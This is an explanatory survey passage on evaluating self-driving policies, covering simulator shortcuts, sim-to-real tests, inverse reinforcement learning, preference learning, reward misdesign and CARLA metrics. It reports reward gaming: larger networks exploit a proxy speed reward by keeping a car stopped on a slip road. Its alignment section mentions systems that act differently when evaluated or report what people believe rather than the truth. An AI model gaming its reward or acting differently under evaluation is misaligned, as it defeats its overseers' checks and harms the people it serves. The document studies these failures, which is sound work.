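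DAVE-2 also drove ten miles of the Garden State Parkway, a New Jersey highway, without an intervention. By the 3/n rule, this is compatible with a true rate as high as one intervention every 3.3 miles. Bojarski and colleagues reported in 2020 that early versions of the system averaged about 10 km (6 miles) between interventions on that highway. If interventions came at random at that rate, about one ten-mile run in five would have none.

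A public demonstration in Las Vegas in January 2017 showed how much the system still depended on its surroundings. The team trained it on data recorded on the demonstration course during a rainy spell. When the sun came out, the car drove worse, and when workers changed the fences and banners beside the course, it failed to stay in its lanes. The training data had not covered these changes in weather and decorations. The engineers retrained the system on the spot with new recordings, and the car then carried hundreds of passengers without trouble.

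### A shortcut in the warped images

By mid-2020, the system, now called PilotNet, averaged about 500 km of highway between interventions. On one trip to North Carolina and back, it needed a single highway intervention in about 1,300 km. This measure covered simple highway driving and excluded places where highways split or merge.

The team relied on a later simulator, which also warped recorded video, to choose between versions of PilotNet. For a long time, versions that did better in the simulator also did better on the road. But in mid-2019, the distance between interventions kept rising in the simulator while the real car became less stable.

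The engineers got their first clue by accident, when some recordings of lane changes got into the simulator tests. Networks trained only to stay in lane carried out the lane changes perfectly, because they were following the path of the car that had made the recording.

The cause was the warping software, which treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and so distorted upright objects such as lamp posts. Bojarski and colleagues had mentioned this distortion in 2016 but did not think it was a major problem for training. In the training data, however, undistorted images were paired with the steering of a driver already on the right path, and distorted images with steering back towards that path. A network could therefore learn to steer from the distortion. Because the simulator warped its images in the same way, the network could use the distortion there to return to the recorded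 path, which was usually near the middle of the lane. Real roads contain no such distortion, so this cue was a shortcut, meaning one that predicts the right answer in the test but not in the target task. It came from the technique that had taught the network to recover.

To test for this, the engineers had a person drive the same stretch of the Garden State Parkway twice, once near the left edge of a lane and once near its right edge. The simulator then replayed both recordings. A network that follows the road should take the same position both times, while one that uses the distortion will move with the human driver. If the human drives one metre left of centre and then one metre right, and the network drives half a metre left and then half a metre right, the network scores 50%. A network that always drives 20 centimetres too far left scores zero, because its error does not depend on the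 recording.

Versions tuned for the best simulator results often scored above 50%. The team then changed the training target from the path the human had driven to a lane centre that people had marked by hand. Human drivers typically wander by about 20 centimetres, so distance from the recorded path no longer indicated distance from the lane centre. Scores fell below 5%, and the cars drove very well on the road.

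This is a serious problem for ranking claims. The simulator predicted road performance well until the engineers had spent long enough choosing whatever scored best in it. Once people start optimising for a simplified test, its past correlation with road performance is weaker evidence that it still predicts that performance.

### A miniature car and its digital twin

Running the same tests in simulation and in reality is much cheaper with a small car. In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella used a Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale electric model, on an indoor track 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide. They also built a digital twin, a simulated copy of the car, track and room with matching camera settings and speed.

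They tested three lane-keeping networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. Each had one version trained on 30 laps of human driving on the real track and another trained on 30 laps in the simulator. No network had to move between the simulator and the real track, so the comparison showed whether test results carried over. All six versions could drive 50 laps without leaving the road.

In normal driving, the steering commands in simulation and reality showed no statistically significant difference, but the car's position in the lane differed for all three networks. The physical car followed a rougher path with more corrections. Real images contain more noise, and a real steering mechanism takes time to respond. Comparing only the steering commands would have suggested that the simulation matched reality, much as low prediction error can be a poor guide to driving success in simulated towns. The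 position measurements were estimates from the camera, with an average error of 2.3 centimetres, only about 4% of the road's width.

Stocco and colleagues then disturbed the camera images during 642 single-lap runs. Most runs used 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, artificial fog and changes in brightness, each at five strengths. The rest used adversarial perturbations, faint patterns calculated from a network's training images to push its steering to one side. In the table, a lap is clean if the car never left the road, and a car is lost if it left the road and could not get back. The remaining cars left the road but recovered.

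| Network and disturbance | Clean laps, simulated | Clean laps, physical | Lost cars, simulated | Lost cars, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, corruptions (95 runs in each world) | 38 | 29 | 41 | 57 |
| Chauffeur, corruptions (95) | 32 | 27 | 46 | 66 |
| Epoch, corruptions (95) | 18 | 23 | 65 | 68 |
| DAVE-2, adversarial (12) | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Chauffeur, adversarial (12) | 4 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
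| Epoch, adversarial (12) | 0 | 2 | 12 | 10 |

Corruptions did more harm to the physical car than to the simulated one. Across the three networks, 191 of 285 physical runs ended with a lost car, compared with 152 of 285 simulated runs. But adversarial patterns worked less well on the physical car, perhaps because noise in real images interfered with them.

For individual corruptions, the failure was equally severe in simulation and on the physical car in 58% of cases, worse for the physical car in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. Some agreement was bound to happen, since over half the runs in each setting ended with a lost car. For adversarial patterns, the severity matched in 20 of 36 cases and was worse in simulation in the other 16. Stocco and colleagues conclude that developers can test against such attacks in simulation alone. On this evidence, that would be cautious, but developers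 would also have judged Chauffeur vulnerable to attacks that never took the physical car off the road.

The networks ranked in the same order in simulation and on the real track. In both, DAVE-2 coped best with corruptions and worst with adversarial patterns. With only three networks, any particular order has a one-in-six chance of appearing by luck, so this is encouraging but weak evidence of relative validity. The simulator was a less reliable guide to which disturbances were dangerous. Under changes in lighting and contrast, the networks drove 18 clean laps out of 45 in simulation but only 7 on the real track. With reduced image resolution, they drove 30 in simulation and 35 on the track.

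The physical car failed 25 of the 86 tests (29%) that the simulated cars had passed. To see whether the networks' uncertainty could have predicted these failures, the researchers switched off random parts of each network and measured how much its steering commands varied. The 42 cases with higher uncertainty included 21 of the 25 failures. A developer who repeated only those 42 on the physical car would have skipped about half the physical tests and missed four failures, in all of which the car left the track for good.

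Even the physical tests were simplified. Software added the fog and blur to the images, so the experiment did not test the car in real fog. The tests also used only one track, with no other vehicles and a top speed of 5 km/h.

### Moving a policy from the simulator to the track

Training a policy in a simulator and then using the same policy on a physical car is harder. Li and Okhrin (2023), in *A Platform-Agnostic Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, did this with Duckiebots, small wheeled robots that drive on model roads. A separate perception module, adjusted for each simulator or robot, estimated the robot's position in its lane and its heading. The policy received these estimates instead of the raw image and learned to drive by reinforcement learning on a simple circular road in one simulator.

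The policy then drove in a second simulator with five harder road layouts. In its fast mode, it outscored both the best human player and a conventional controller with exact position data. Li and Okhrin call this superhuman performance, but their score adds the metres driven to the seconds survived, so it favours speed. On one layout, the policy covered 62 metres in a minute against the controller's 33, but strayed further from the lane centre. In slow mode, it scored about the same as the controller and completed over 90% of the overtaking manoeuvres it began in simulation.

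The policy drove smoothly around all five layouts on real model roads. It also worked on an older robot whose images arrived about 0.2 seconds late, by which time the robot had moved about 8 centimetres. Another learned system went straight from camera images to driving commands, and a third used a neural network to estimate the robot's position in the lane. In simulation, these two matched or beat the policy with the separate perception module, but both failed on the real track. A developer who chose a system by its simulator score could therefore have picked one that did not work.

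The successful policy needed the simulator mainly for practice in control, because the perception module had already dealt with differences in how the roads looked. That fits the idea that control carries over best, but engineers still have to make perception work on every new vehicle. *Testing Nvidia Drive for small cars in toy town* (Laanisto, 2022), a small student project, suggests that some parts of that job are easier than others. Laanisto ran NVIDIA's networks for full-size cars on 1,426 images from a wooden model town with toy cars and people. The object detector found only two of the 11 types of object and labelled only one of them correctly. The network that finds the edges of the open road placed 243 of 280 sampled points correctly. Those points came from only 14 images, but the difference is large. The edge of a road looks much the same at either scale, but a toy pedestrian looks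 little like a real one.

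## Toy highways for teaching machines what people want

In lane following, the goal is simply to keep the car near the middle of the lane. The goal in highway traffic is harder to state, because a driver trades speed against the gap to the car ahead, may prefer one lane to another, and avoids changing lanes too often. Reinforcement learning requires someone to turn all of this into a reward function. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) observed that they could both drive competently but could not confidently write down such a function. They proposed inferring the trade-offs from a person's driving instead, and tried this on a small simulated highway.

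### Learning a style from two minutes of driving

Abbeel and Ng assume that the driver is trying to maximise a weighted sum of features,

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

Here, s is the current situation. Each φ is a feature with a value between 0 and 1, such as whether the car is in the right lane or has hit another car. Each w is a weight that shows how much the driver likes or dislikes that feature. The researchers choose the features but don't know the weights.

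The feature expectations of a policy π are the average totals of the features over a drive:

μ(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t)].

The factor γ is slightly below 1, so later moments count a little less. Multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results gives w·μ(π), the policy's expected total reward. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. A policy that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations does as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own standards, even if nobody learns what they are.

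A near match is nearly as good. If μ_E stands for the demonstrator's feature expectations, then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a list of numbers, the weights are scaled so that ‖w‖ is at most 1, and ε is the distance between the two sets of feature expectations that the researchers are willing to accept.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and measures its feature expectations. It then finds the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. Next, it uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights and adds that policy to the list. It repeats these two steps until no weights give the demonstrator a margin of more than ε. Abbeel and Ng prove that this happens after a limited number of rounds.

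At the end, a person can inspect the policies and pick one, or the computer can choose one at random before each drive, with probabilities that bring the average feature expectations close to the demonstrator's. The guarantee also holds for this mixture, but the mixture may look nothing like the demonstration. For example, if a person spends half of every drive in the left lane and half in the right, a mixture that spends half its drives entirely in the left lane and the other half entirely in the right has the same feature expectations.

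On the toy highway, the car always travelled at 56 mph, faster than all the other traffic. It could steer into any of three lanes or drive along the verge on either side. Five features recorded which lane or verge it was on, and ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each, some of them deliberately bad. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each style, and the researchers picked a policy for each by inspection.

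| Style | Time in collision, demonstrator | Time in collision, learned policy | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Right verge, returning to the road to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

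The learned policies reproduced all five styles, and the weights mostly make sense. For the driver who ignored other cars, for example, the weight on collisions was close to zero and the weight on the middle lane was 0.81. This is good evidence that a program can learn a driving style from a short demonstration, at least where a few features describe the style, but it would be poor evidence about safety. The "nice" policy was in collision for about a tenth of a second in every 17 minutes, or every 25 km, even though it very closely matched, by the algorithm's measure, a person who hit nobody in two minutes.

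### What the guarantee depends on

The proof compares total reward, not weights. Many sets of weights can explain the same behaviour, so Abbeel and Ng do not claim to recover the driver's true reward, and the weights may not suit a different car. The toy car had no brake, so even a careful driver sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. The "nice" demonstrator spent 6.6% of the time on the right-hand verge, and the weight against driving there was only −0.004. With that weight, a car that could brake might still drive on the verge too readily.

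The guarantee also depends on the list of features. If the list omits something the driver cares about, the learned policy can do worse, by an amount that grows with how much the driver cares about it. If the features record only lanes and cars, for example, the program will not learn a driver's habit of giving cyclists plenty of room. Brooks made a similar complaint about planning programs whose programmers had already decided what in the room mattered. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) tried to reduce this dependence with a program that builds its own features, though only by combining measurements that someone has given it. They compared it with Abbeel and Ng's method on a simulated highway.

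The proof doesn't require a perfect demonstrator, but it guarantees only that the learned policy will match the demonstrator's performance, so the competence has to come from the person. The nasty driver's demonstrations produced a nasty policy, as the theorem implies.

The theorem also requires far more data than the experiment used. With 15 features, it takes about 19,000 demonstrations to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the learner's total reward differs from the demonstrator's by at most a tenth of the largest possible total. Abbeel and Ng used one demonstration for each style. The bound covers the worst case, and in a separate experiment on a grid of squares, a few demonstrations were enough to come close to the expert's performance. But the theorem does not explain why one drive per style was enough on the highway.

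### Choosing between two drives

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) say in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that some driving, such as an aggressive manoeuvre, is hard to demonstrate, and that people also struggle to put a number on how good a drive was. They therefore showed people pairs of short simulated drives and asked which drive in each pair was better.

The computer keeps a probability for every possible set of weights and updates it after each answer. Stanford ILIAD's *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), an explanation of follow-up work from a Stanford robotics laboratory, gives the rule as

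p(w | answer) ∝ p(answer | w) × p(w).

Weights that made the answer likely gain probability, and weights that made it unlikely lose it. People are not perfectly consistent, so a common assumption is that someone with weights w chooses A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))),

where R is the total reward of a drive under those weights. If the two rewards are equal, the choice is a coin toss. If one is much larger, the person nearly always picks it.

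Suppose a person is either hurried or cautious, with a 50% probability of each. A hurried person puts a weight of 2 on speed and 1 on the gap to the car ahead, and a cautious person reverses these weights. Drive A is one unit faster, and drive B keeps a gap one unit larger. The hurried person would choose B about 27% of the time, and the cautious person about 73%. After the person chooses B once, the probability that they are cautious rises from 50% to 73%. A second choice of B in a similar query raises it to 88%.

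The queries also need to be informative. If A is a pleasant drive and B hits a wall, almost everyone will choose A, so the answer provides almost no information. Since a choice between two drives gives at most one bit, ten answers can separate at most 1,024 possibilities. Sadigh and colleagues had the computer construct each pair of drives so that the answer would eliminate as much of the remaining space of weights as possible. In simulated driving, this method found the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their queries or did not construct new drives for them.

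They then ran a study with real people and learned similar rewards for different participants. The participants may have had similar preferences, or the features may have been too coarse to show their differences.

Later researchers mostly tried to get more from each person's time. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, generated queries in batches so that people spent less time waiting for the next one. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) added questions about individual features, which brought the learned reward closer to people's preferences in a laboratory study of driving style. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, combined demonstrations with comparisons because good demonstrations are hard to get and each comparison provides little information.

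None of these methods can learn what people want in a situation that the questions leave out. Sadigh and colleagues note that the learned reward depends strongly on the surroundings and drives that people saw during training. If no question includes a cyclist, the reward's weight on cyclists stays at its starting value.

### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

Abbeel and Ng's toy highway had a driver but no passenger. With a self-driving car, the person who demonstrates the driving will later be a passenger, and may then want a different style of driving from the one they demonstrated.

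*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile course with a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. In a later session, they rode as passengers while the simulated car drove four parts of the course in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. They did not know that one style was their own. The researchers had changed the scenery and the order of the tasks, and smoothed out the wobbles that had let some people in a pilot study recognise their own driving.

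Basu and colleagues scored how defensive each style was, using measurements such as the distance to the car ahead and the speed in turns. Overall, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own on at least one task.

The students tended to prefer the driving style they thought was their own, but they were bad at recognising their actual style. On each task, 80% to 93% gave their top rating to the style they considered closest to theirs, while 46% to 67% misidentified their own. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they believed was theirs, which correlated at only 0.40 with that of their actual style. One student, watching a replay of their own driving, complained that the car was leaving more room than they would have left.

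The result is suggestive but not strong. The statistical test treated each student's ratings on different tasks as independent, but they are probably related, so the true uncertainty is larger than the p-value implies. Only two of the four tasks showed a significant difference individually. On another, with a slow car ahead, the average preferred style was slightly more aggressive than the students' own. The simulator didn't move, so nobody felt the car brake or swerve. People might prefer even more cautious driving in a real car, but this experiment cannot show that.

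Abbeel and Ng's theorem still holds, so a policy that matches someone's driving does well by the standards that person applied at the wheel. But Basu and colleagues' study suggests that those may be the wrong standards for a passenger, in which case collecting more demonstrations would only reproduce the wrong style more accurately. Asking people to compare drives is more promising, because they can judge drives without having to perform them. But preferences in the study varied from task to task, so weights learned from one kind of manoeuvre may not suit another.

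### Rewards that favour a crash

Many researchers skip demonstrations and comparisons and write the reward function themselves. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and analysed ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed the higher total.

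One of the seven came from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used simulator of town driving. Knox and colleagues assumed a 1 km route and a speed of 60 km/h, and counted the collision as total damage, with the car completely out of its lane.

| Part of the reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per metre of progress | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 per km/h of speed gained | 3 | 0 | 3 |
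| −0.00002 for total damage | −0.00002 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 for leaving the lane completely | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |

Even if the penalty for damage were a million times larger, the crash would still earn 481 points and the parked car none. Arriving safely earns the most, so the reward would not encourage crashing in a policy that could always arrive. It favors the wrong choice when the car can only drive badly or stay parked.

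Even a reward that puts the parked car ahead of the crash can accept a great deal of risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues looked for the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying put have the same expected reward:

G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

In a study of junctions where the driver's view is partly blocked, the reward was +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each fifth of a second. By the study's estimate, this gives a total of −1 for waiting until time runs out, 0.8 for crossing and −10.1 for crashing halfway. Trying to cross therefore earns the same on average as waiting if 9.1/10.9 of attempts, or about 83%, succeed and the rest end in a crash. A car that crashed once for every five successful crossings would earn about as much as one that never moved, although it would have a collision roughly every 110 metres.

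Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often drunk drivers aged 16 or 17 crash, and none of the nine reward functions required a car to be safer than those drivers. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real safety standards do not apply.

Small crash penalties have a practical purpose. An untrained system crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

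The usual way of designing rewards makes such flaws easy to miss. All eight of the research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked by trial and error. They wrote a reward, watched what the car learned, and adjusted the reward until the driving looked acceptable. This fits the reward to one learning algorithm, one simulator and a certain amount of training. If any of these later changes, the car may start to exploit a flaw it never reached before.

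### When a larger network stops merging

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how the effects of a flawed reward change as the learner becomes more capable. They wrote nine slightly wrong rewards, called proxy rewards, for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. They trained networks of different sizes on each proxy and scored the results by the true reward.

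In one of the traffic tasks, cars join a highway from a side road. Most of the cars follow simple rules that imitate human drivers, and the trained policy sets the acceleration of the rest. It receives the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars just in front and behind. The true aim is to keep journey times short, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. The two goals are similar, and with small neural networks they worked in almost the same way. The policy slowed the highway traffic a little and let cars merge.

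Larger networks kept the car stopped on the side road. The highway traffic, which made up most of the cars, no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose. The average journey time also rose sharply, because the passengers in the stopped car were stuck.

A policy can raise the average speed and still make the average journey longer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway, two are waiting to join, and all 22 have 3 km to go. If the two cars merge, the highway cars average 25 m/s and the merging cars 20 m/s. If the two cars stay put, the highway cars reach 30 m/s, and the simulation counts each stuck car as having travelled for 1,000 seconds. Keeping the two cars off the highway raises the average speed from 24.5 to 27.3 m/s, but it also raises the average journey time from 123 to 182 seconds.

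Pan and colleagues call such an abrupt change in behaviour a phase transition. They found phase transitions in four of the nine cases, including three of the four traffic rewards. In a fifth case, the true reward fell without an abrupt change, and in the remaining four it did not fall. More capable learners therefore don't always exploit a flawed reward. In the Atari game, larger networks often earned more of both the proxy and the true reward. Factors other than network size also mattered. In a traffic task, giving the policy finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same.

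Testing a reward on a weak agent can therefore miss failures that appear with a stronger one. A researcher who tried only the small networks would have seen sensible merging and approved the reward. Extrapolating from their results would not have predicted the change either. The proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated in most of the nine cases, but the failures still occurred. NVIDIA's engineers had a similar problem with PilotNet. They kept choosing versions by simulator score until the score stopped predicting how the car drove on the road.

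This experiment offers a small, concrete parallel to Soares's argument that control methods may suddenly stop working as AI systems become more capable. The parallel is limited because the larger networks did the same narrow task slightly better and gained no new kinds of ability. The experiment also supports the use of small test beds. Pan and colleagues found the abrupt change with few resources, in a simulation where they could calculate the true reward and vary the size of the network while keeping everything else fixed. They propose using such cases to test methods that compare a new policy with a trusted one and flag suspicious behaviour. On a real highway, passengers would notice within minutes if a car refused to merge, but a subtler fault could go unnoticed for much longer.

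### Learned rewards under pressure

Learning the reward from people's choices does not remove this problem, because the learned reward is also only an approximation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses what happens when a system generates outputs to score well on such a reward. It is not about driving, but its model fits the toy highway easily. The learned reward is

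r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is how acceptable an output really is, s is some irrelevant quality that people's choices happened to reward, and α is between 0 and 1. As the system optimises r more strongly, it shifts towards outputs with a high r, which may owe much of their score to s. The paper constructs an example in which optimisation makes acceptable outputs less common even though the reward had looked predictive in training.

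Suppose people watching simulated drives tend to choose smooth ones, including some that follow the car ahead too closely. A reward learned from their choices might score each drive as 0.7q + 0.3s, where q is the quality of the driving and s is its smoothness. A safe but slightly jerky drive with q = 0.9 and s = 0 scores 0.63, while a smooth drive that follows too closely, with q = 0.6 and s = 1, scores 0.72. A terrible drive with q = 0.1 and s = 0 scores 0.07. Because the learned reward correctly ranks the terrible drive last, it would look good in a test made up mostly of terrible drives, but an optimiser would still choose the drive that follows too closely.

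This adds a warning to the 2017 and 2018 results on simulated preferences. Researchers often check a learned reward by measuring how well it predicts people's choices between ordinary drives. They should also optimise it hard and ask people about the resulting drives.

### Is driving a good test bed for alignment?

Simulated driving is convenient for alignment research because nearly everyone understands the task and mistakes are easy to see. Researchers disagree about how closely it resembles controlling more general AI systems.

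A car's goals can be hard to define. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always stops halfway to the destination with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Both make the same average progress, but hardly anyone would choose the first for a journey to work. Some sceptics say that a car's goals are clear and that it fails mostly at perception, for example by not recognising an object in the snow. In a forum exchange, a defender of driving as a test bed replied that the difficult part is deciding what to do about the unrecognised object. A car that brakes for everything unfamiliar would be slow and infuriating.

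The same defender conceded that what we want from a car, though complicated, is simpler than what we want in general. A perfect solution for driving would therefore leave much of alignment unsolved, so failures in driving are more informative than successes. Experienced researchers wrote rewards that scored a wreck above a parked car, in a task they knew well, and there is little reason to expect them to do better with vaguer goals. This inference could still be wrong, because a general system might know enough about people to realise that nobody wants to sit on a slip road forever, while Pan and colleagues' agents on the toy highway had only positions and speeds to go on.

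Another objection is that the most worrying failures of advanced AI do not occur in cars. Some alignment theorists worry about a system that reports what a person would believe instead of what is true, or one that recognises when it is being evaluated and behaves differently afterwards. With a car, engineers can usually check the facts, and a car that drives badly does so because it cannot drive better. Other researchers reply that any misaligned system must misbehave in some situations, so tools for finding those situations should be useful for both cars and advanced AI. That is plausible for general methods of searching for failures, but a lane-keeping network would give a tool for detecting whether a system is honest about what it knows little to detect.

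Some of these theorists also say that they need AI systems to respect only very simple human preferences, such as staying alive and keeping control of important decisions. If they are right, they don't need a system to learn exactly how much room a passenger likes at 56 mph, and the harder problem is making sure that a capable system acts on the simple preferences when nobody can check. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can't help study that problem, because a policy could not detect from its 15 features whether anyone was watching.

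## Simulated towns: prediction error and driving success in CARLA

Policies on the toy highway received the positions of nearby cars as numbers and never came to a junction. To drive through a town, a policy has to find the road, other cars and pedestrians in a camera image and turn in the right places. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) introduced a free simulator for practising this. The simulator runs on a commercial game engine and supplies camera images of streets with buildings, traffic lights, moving cars and pedestrians, in 18 combinations of weather and light. The pedestrians mostly keep to pavements and crossings but can step into the road anywhere. If a car hits one, the simulator deletes the pedestrian and soon adds another elsewhere.

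### The first benchmark

The first version of CARLA had two small towns. The researchers trained policies in Town 1, which had 2.9 km of road, and reserved Town 2, which had 1.4 km, for testing. They also reserved two of the six kinds of weather for testing. Each policy attempted four tasks: driving straight to a goal, reaching a goal one turn away, following a longer route through an empty town, and doing the same among cars and pedestrians. The longer routes averaged 770 metres in Town 1 and 360 metres in Town 2. A route planner told the policy which way to go at each junction.

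A run counted as a success if the car reached the goal within the time that the best route would take at 10 km/h. The car could ignore speed limits and traffic lights. The simulator recorded collisions separately, and a collision did not end the run or make it a failure.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared three approaches. The first was a modular pipeline, in which one network labelled the parts of each image as road, lane marking, moving object and so on, and hand-written rules chose a path. The second learned by imitation from about 14 hours of human driving. The third learned by reinforcement learning over about 12 days of simulated driving. Knox and colleagues later found that its reward function scored crashing halfway along the route higher than staying parked. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal in familiar weather, first in Town 1 and then in Town 2.

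| Task | Modular pipeline | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 98% → 92% | 95% → 97% | 89% → 74% |
| One turn | 82% → 61% | 89% → 59% | 34% → 12% |
| Longer route, empty town | 80% → 24% | 86% → 40% | 14% → 3% |
| Longer route, with traffic | 77% → 24% | 83% → 38% | 7% → 2% |

On the longer routes, every approach lost more than half its successes in the new town. New weather in Town 1 reduced success far less, and the imitation policy still completed 82% of the routes with traffic. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the difference to training, which included four kinds of weather but only one town. They conclude that the modular pipeline and the imitation policy performed about equally well, although the pipeline was more fragile because the whole system failed when its perception did. They don't treat the poor result for reinforcement learning as final,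 since they could not run the many trials normally needed to tune such a system.

Traffic made little difference to the success rates in the table because a car could hit something, carry on and still succeed. In Town 2, the imitation policy's success rate fell by two percentage points when traffic was added, and the modular pipeline's did not change. Yet the imitation policy drove an average of only 400 metres between hitting fixed objects, 590 metres between hitting cars and 1,880 metres between hitting pedestrians, according to the separate record of collisions. Together, that is a collision about every 210 metres, on routes that averaged 360 metres.

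### Prediction error and driving success

Even with a free simulator available, many researchers judged their policies by an open-loop test, which measures how far the predicted steering is from a recorded driver's. Codevilla, López and colleagues used CARLA to test how well this error predicts driving success in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018).

The researchers trained 45 networks on recordings of an expert program that had access to the exact position of everything in the town. The networks differed in depth, in training method, and in the amount and kind of data, which ranged from 12 minutes to 80 hours of driving. At 11 points during each network's training, the researchers measured its steering error on recorded drives and its success rate on 25 routes with traffic. They computed the ordinary correlation between the two measures in Town 2, in weather absent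 from the training data, after dropping the half of the results with the largest errors.

The usual measure is the average squared error on images from a forward-facing camera. Its correlation with driving success was only 0.39 (ignoring the sign, since a smaller error should go with more success), so a straight-line relationship with the error accounts for about 15% (0.39 squared) of the variation in success.

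Changing the recordings raised the correlation most. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included moments when the expert was steering back after a program had pushed the car off course. With images from two additional cameras, pointing 30 degrees left and right, it reached 0.77. Because of compounding error, a policy's mistakes in off-course positions predict how well it drives better than its mistakes on the expert's path do.

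Many existing collections of recorded drives have only a forward-facing camera, so the researchers also tried different ways of scoring the same images. The average absolute error raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.61. A measure that sorts steering into left, straight and right, and counts how often the policy picks a different one from the expert, reached 0.65. Another, the thresholded relative error, reached 0.64. It counts the share of moments at which

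|predicted steering − expert's steering| ≥ α × |expert's steering|,

where α is a small number such as 0.1. This measure is very strict on a straight road, where the expert hardly steers at all. With α at 0.1, even the best networks failed it on about nine images in ten.

Two networks in the study had the same average squared error in Town 2, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its routes and the other 56%. In a similar pair that the researchers examined more closely, both networks' predictions often strayed from the expert's, with no obvious difference in quality, but one network made a large error in the middle of a turn. When driving, that network crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The other completed most of its trials.

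An average can hide a mistake like this. At ten images a second, an hour of driving gives 36,000 images from one camera, and a three-second turn accounts for 30 of them. A policy could get that turn completely wrong and offset the error in its average by being very slightly more accurate on straight roads.

The order of the errors matters too. Suppose two policies both point the car one degree off course at every moment. One that alternates between left and right wobbles slightly, while one that always errs to the left drifts about 1.7 metres in ten seconds at 35 km/h, unless it corrects itself. Codevilla and colleagues tried to capture this by adding up errors over successive moments, but this did not improve the correlation, probably because the recording doesn't show whether the policy would correct its drift.

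A developer mostly wants to know which version to keep. The study imitated this choice by varying six features of the training one at a time and checking, in each town, whether the version with the smallest error was also the best driver. This was true in 6 of the 12 cases for squared error and in 10 for thresholded relative error. Guessing would have been right in nearly five cases, so squared error, the standard measure, was barely useful for choosing a version.

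These correlations are rough. With 25 routes, a policy whose true success rate is 50% will often score anywhere from 30% to 70%, so even a perfect error measure could not have reached a correlation of 1. The worse half of the results was also dropped separately for each measure, so the measures were not all judged on the same results. More importantly, the networks only steered. The expert program, which knew where everyone was, controlled the throttle and brake, so the study could not show whether a policy would brake for a pedestrian and set off again afterwards.

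### Cars that stop and stay stopped

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks to copy an expert's throttle and brake as well as the steering, using a camera image, a navigation command and the car's own speed. Some of the networks stopped, for example at a red light, and never moved again. The researchers call this the inertia problem.

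A network trained on recordings of good driving can learn to use the car's own speed as a shortcut. Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and the recorder saves ten images a second. The right action is to stay still in the first 299 images and to pull away in the last. A network can therefore be right 99.7% of the time by learning that a stopped car should stay stopped, without using the color of the light.

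An open-loop test would hardly reveal the fault, because after the network gets one image wrong, the next image comes from a recording in which the expert has already pulled away. But when the network drives, its mistake keeps the car's speed at zero, which leads it to repeat the mistake until time runs out.

More data of the same kind made this worse. The table shows how one type of network did in empty towns after training on 10 and 100 hours of driving, all recorded in Town 1.

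| Test | Reached the goal, 10 h | Reached the goal, 100 h | Ran out of time, 10 h | Ran out of time, 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, familiar weather | 97% | 96% | 1% | 2% |
| Town 2, new weather | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |

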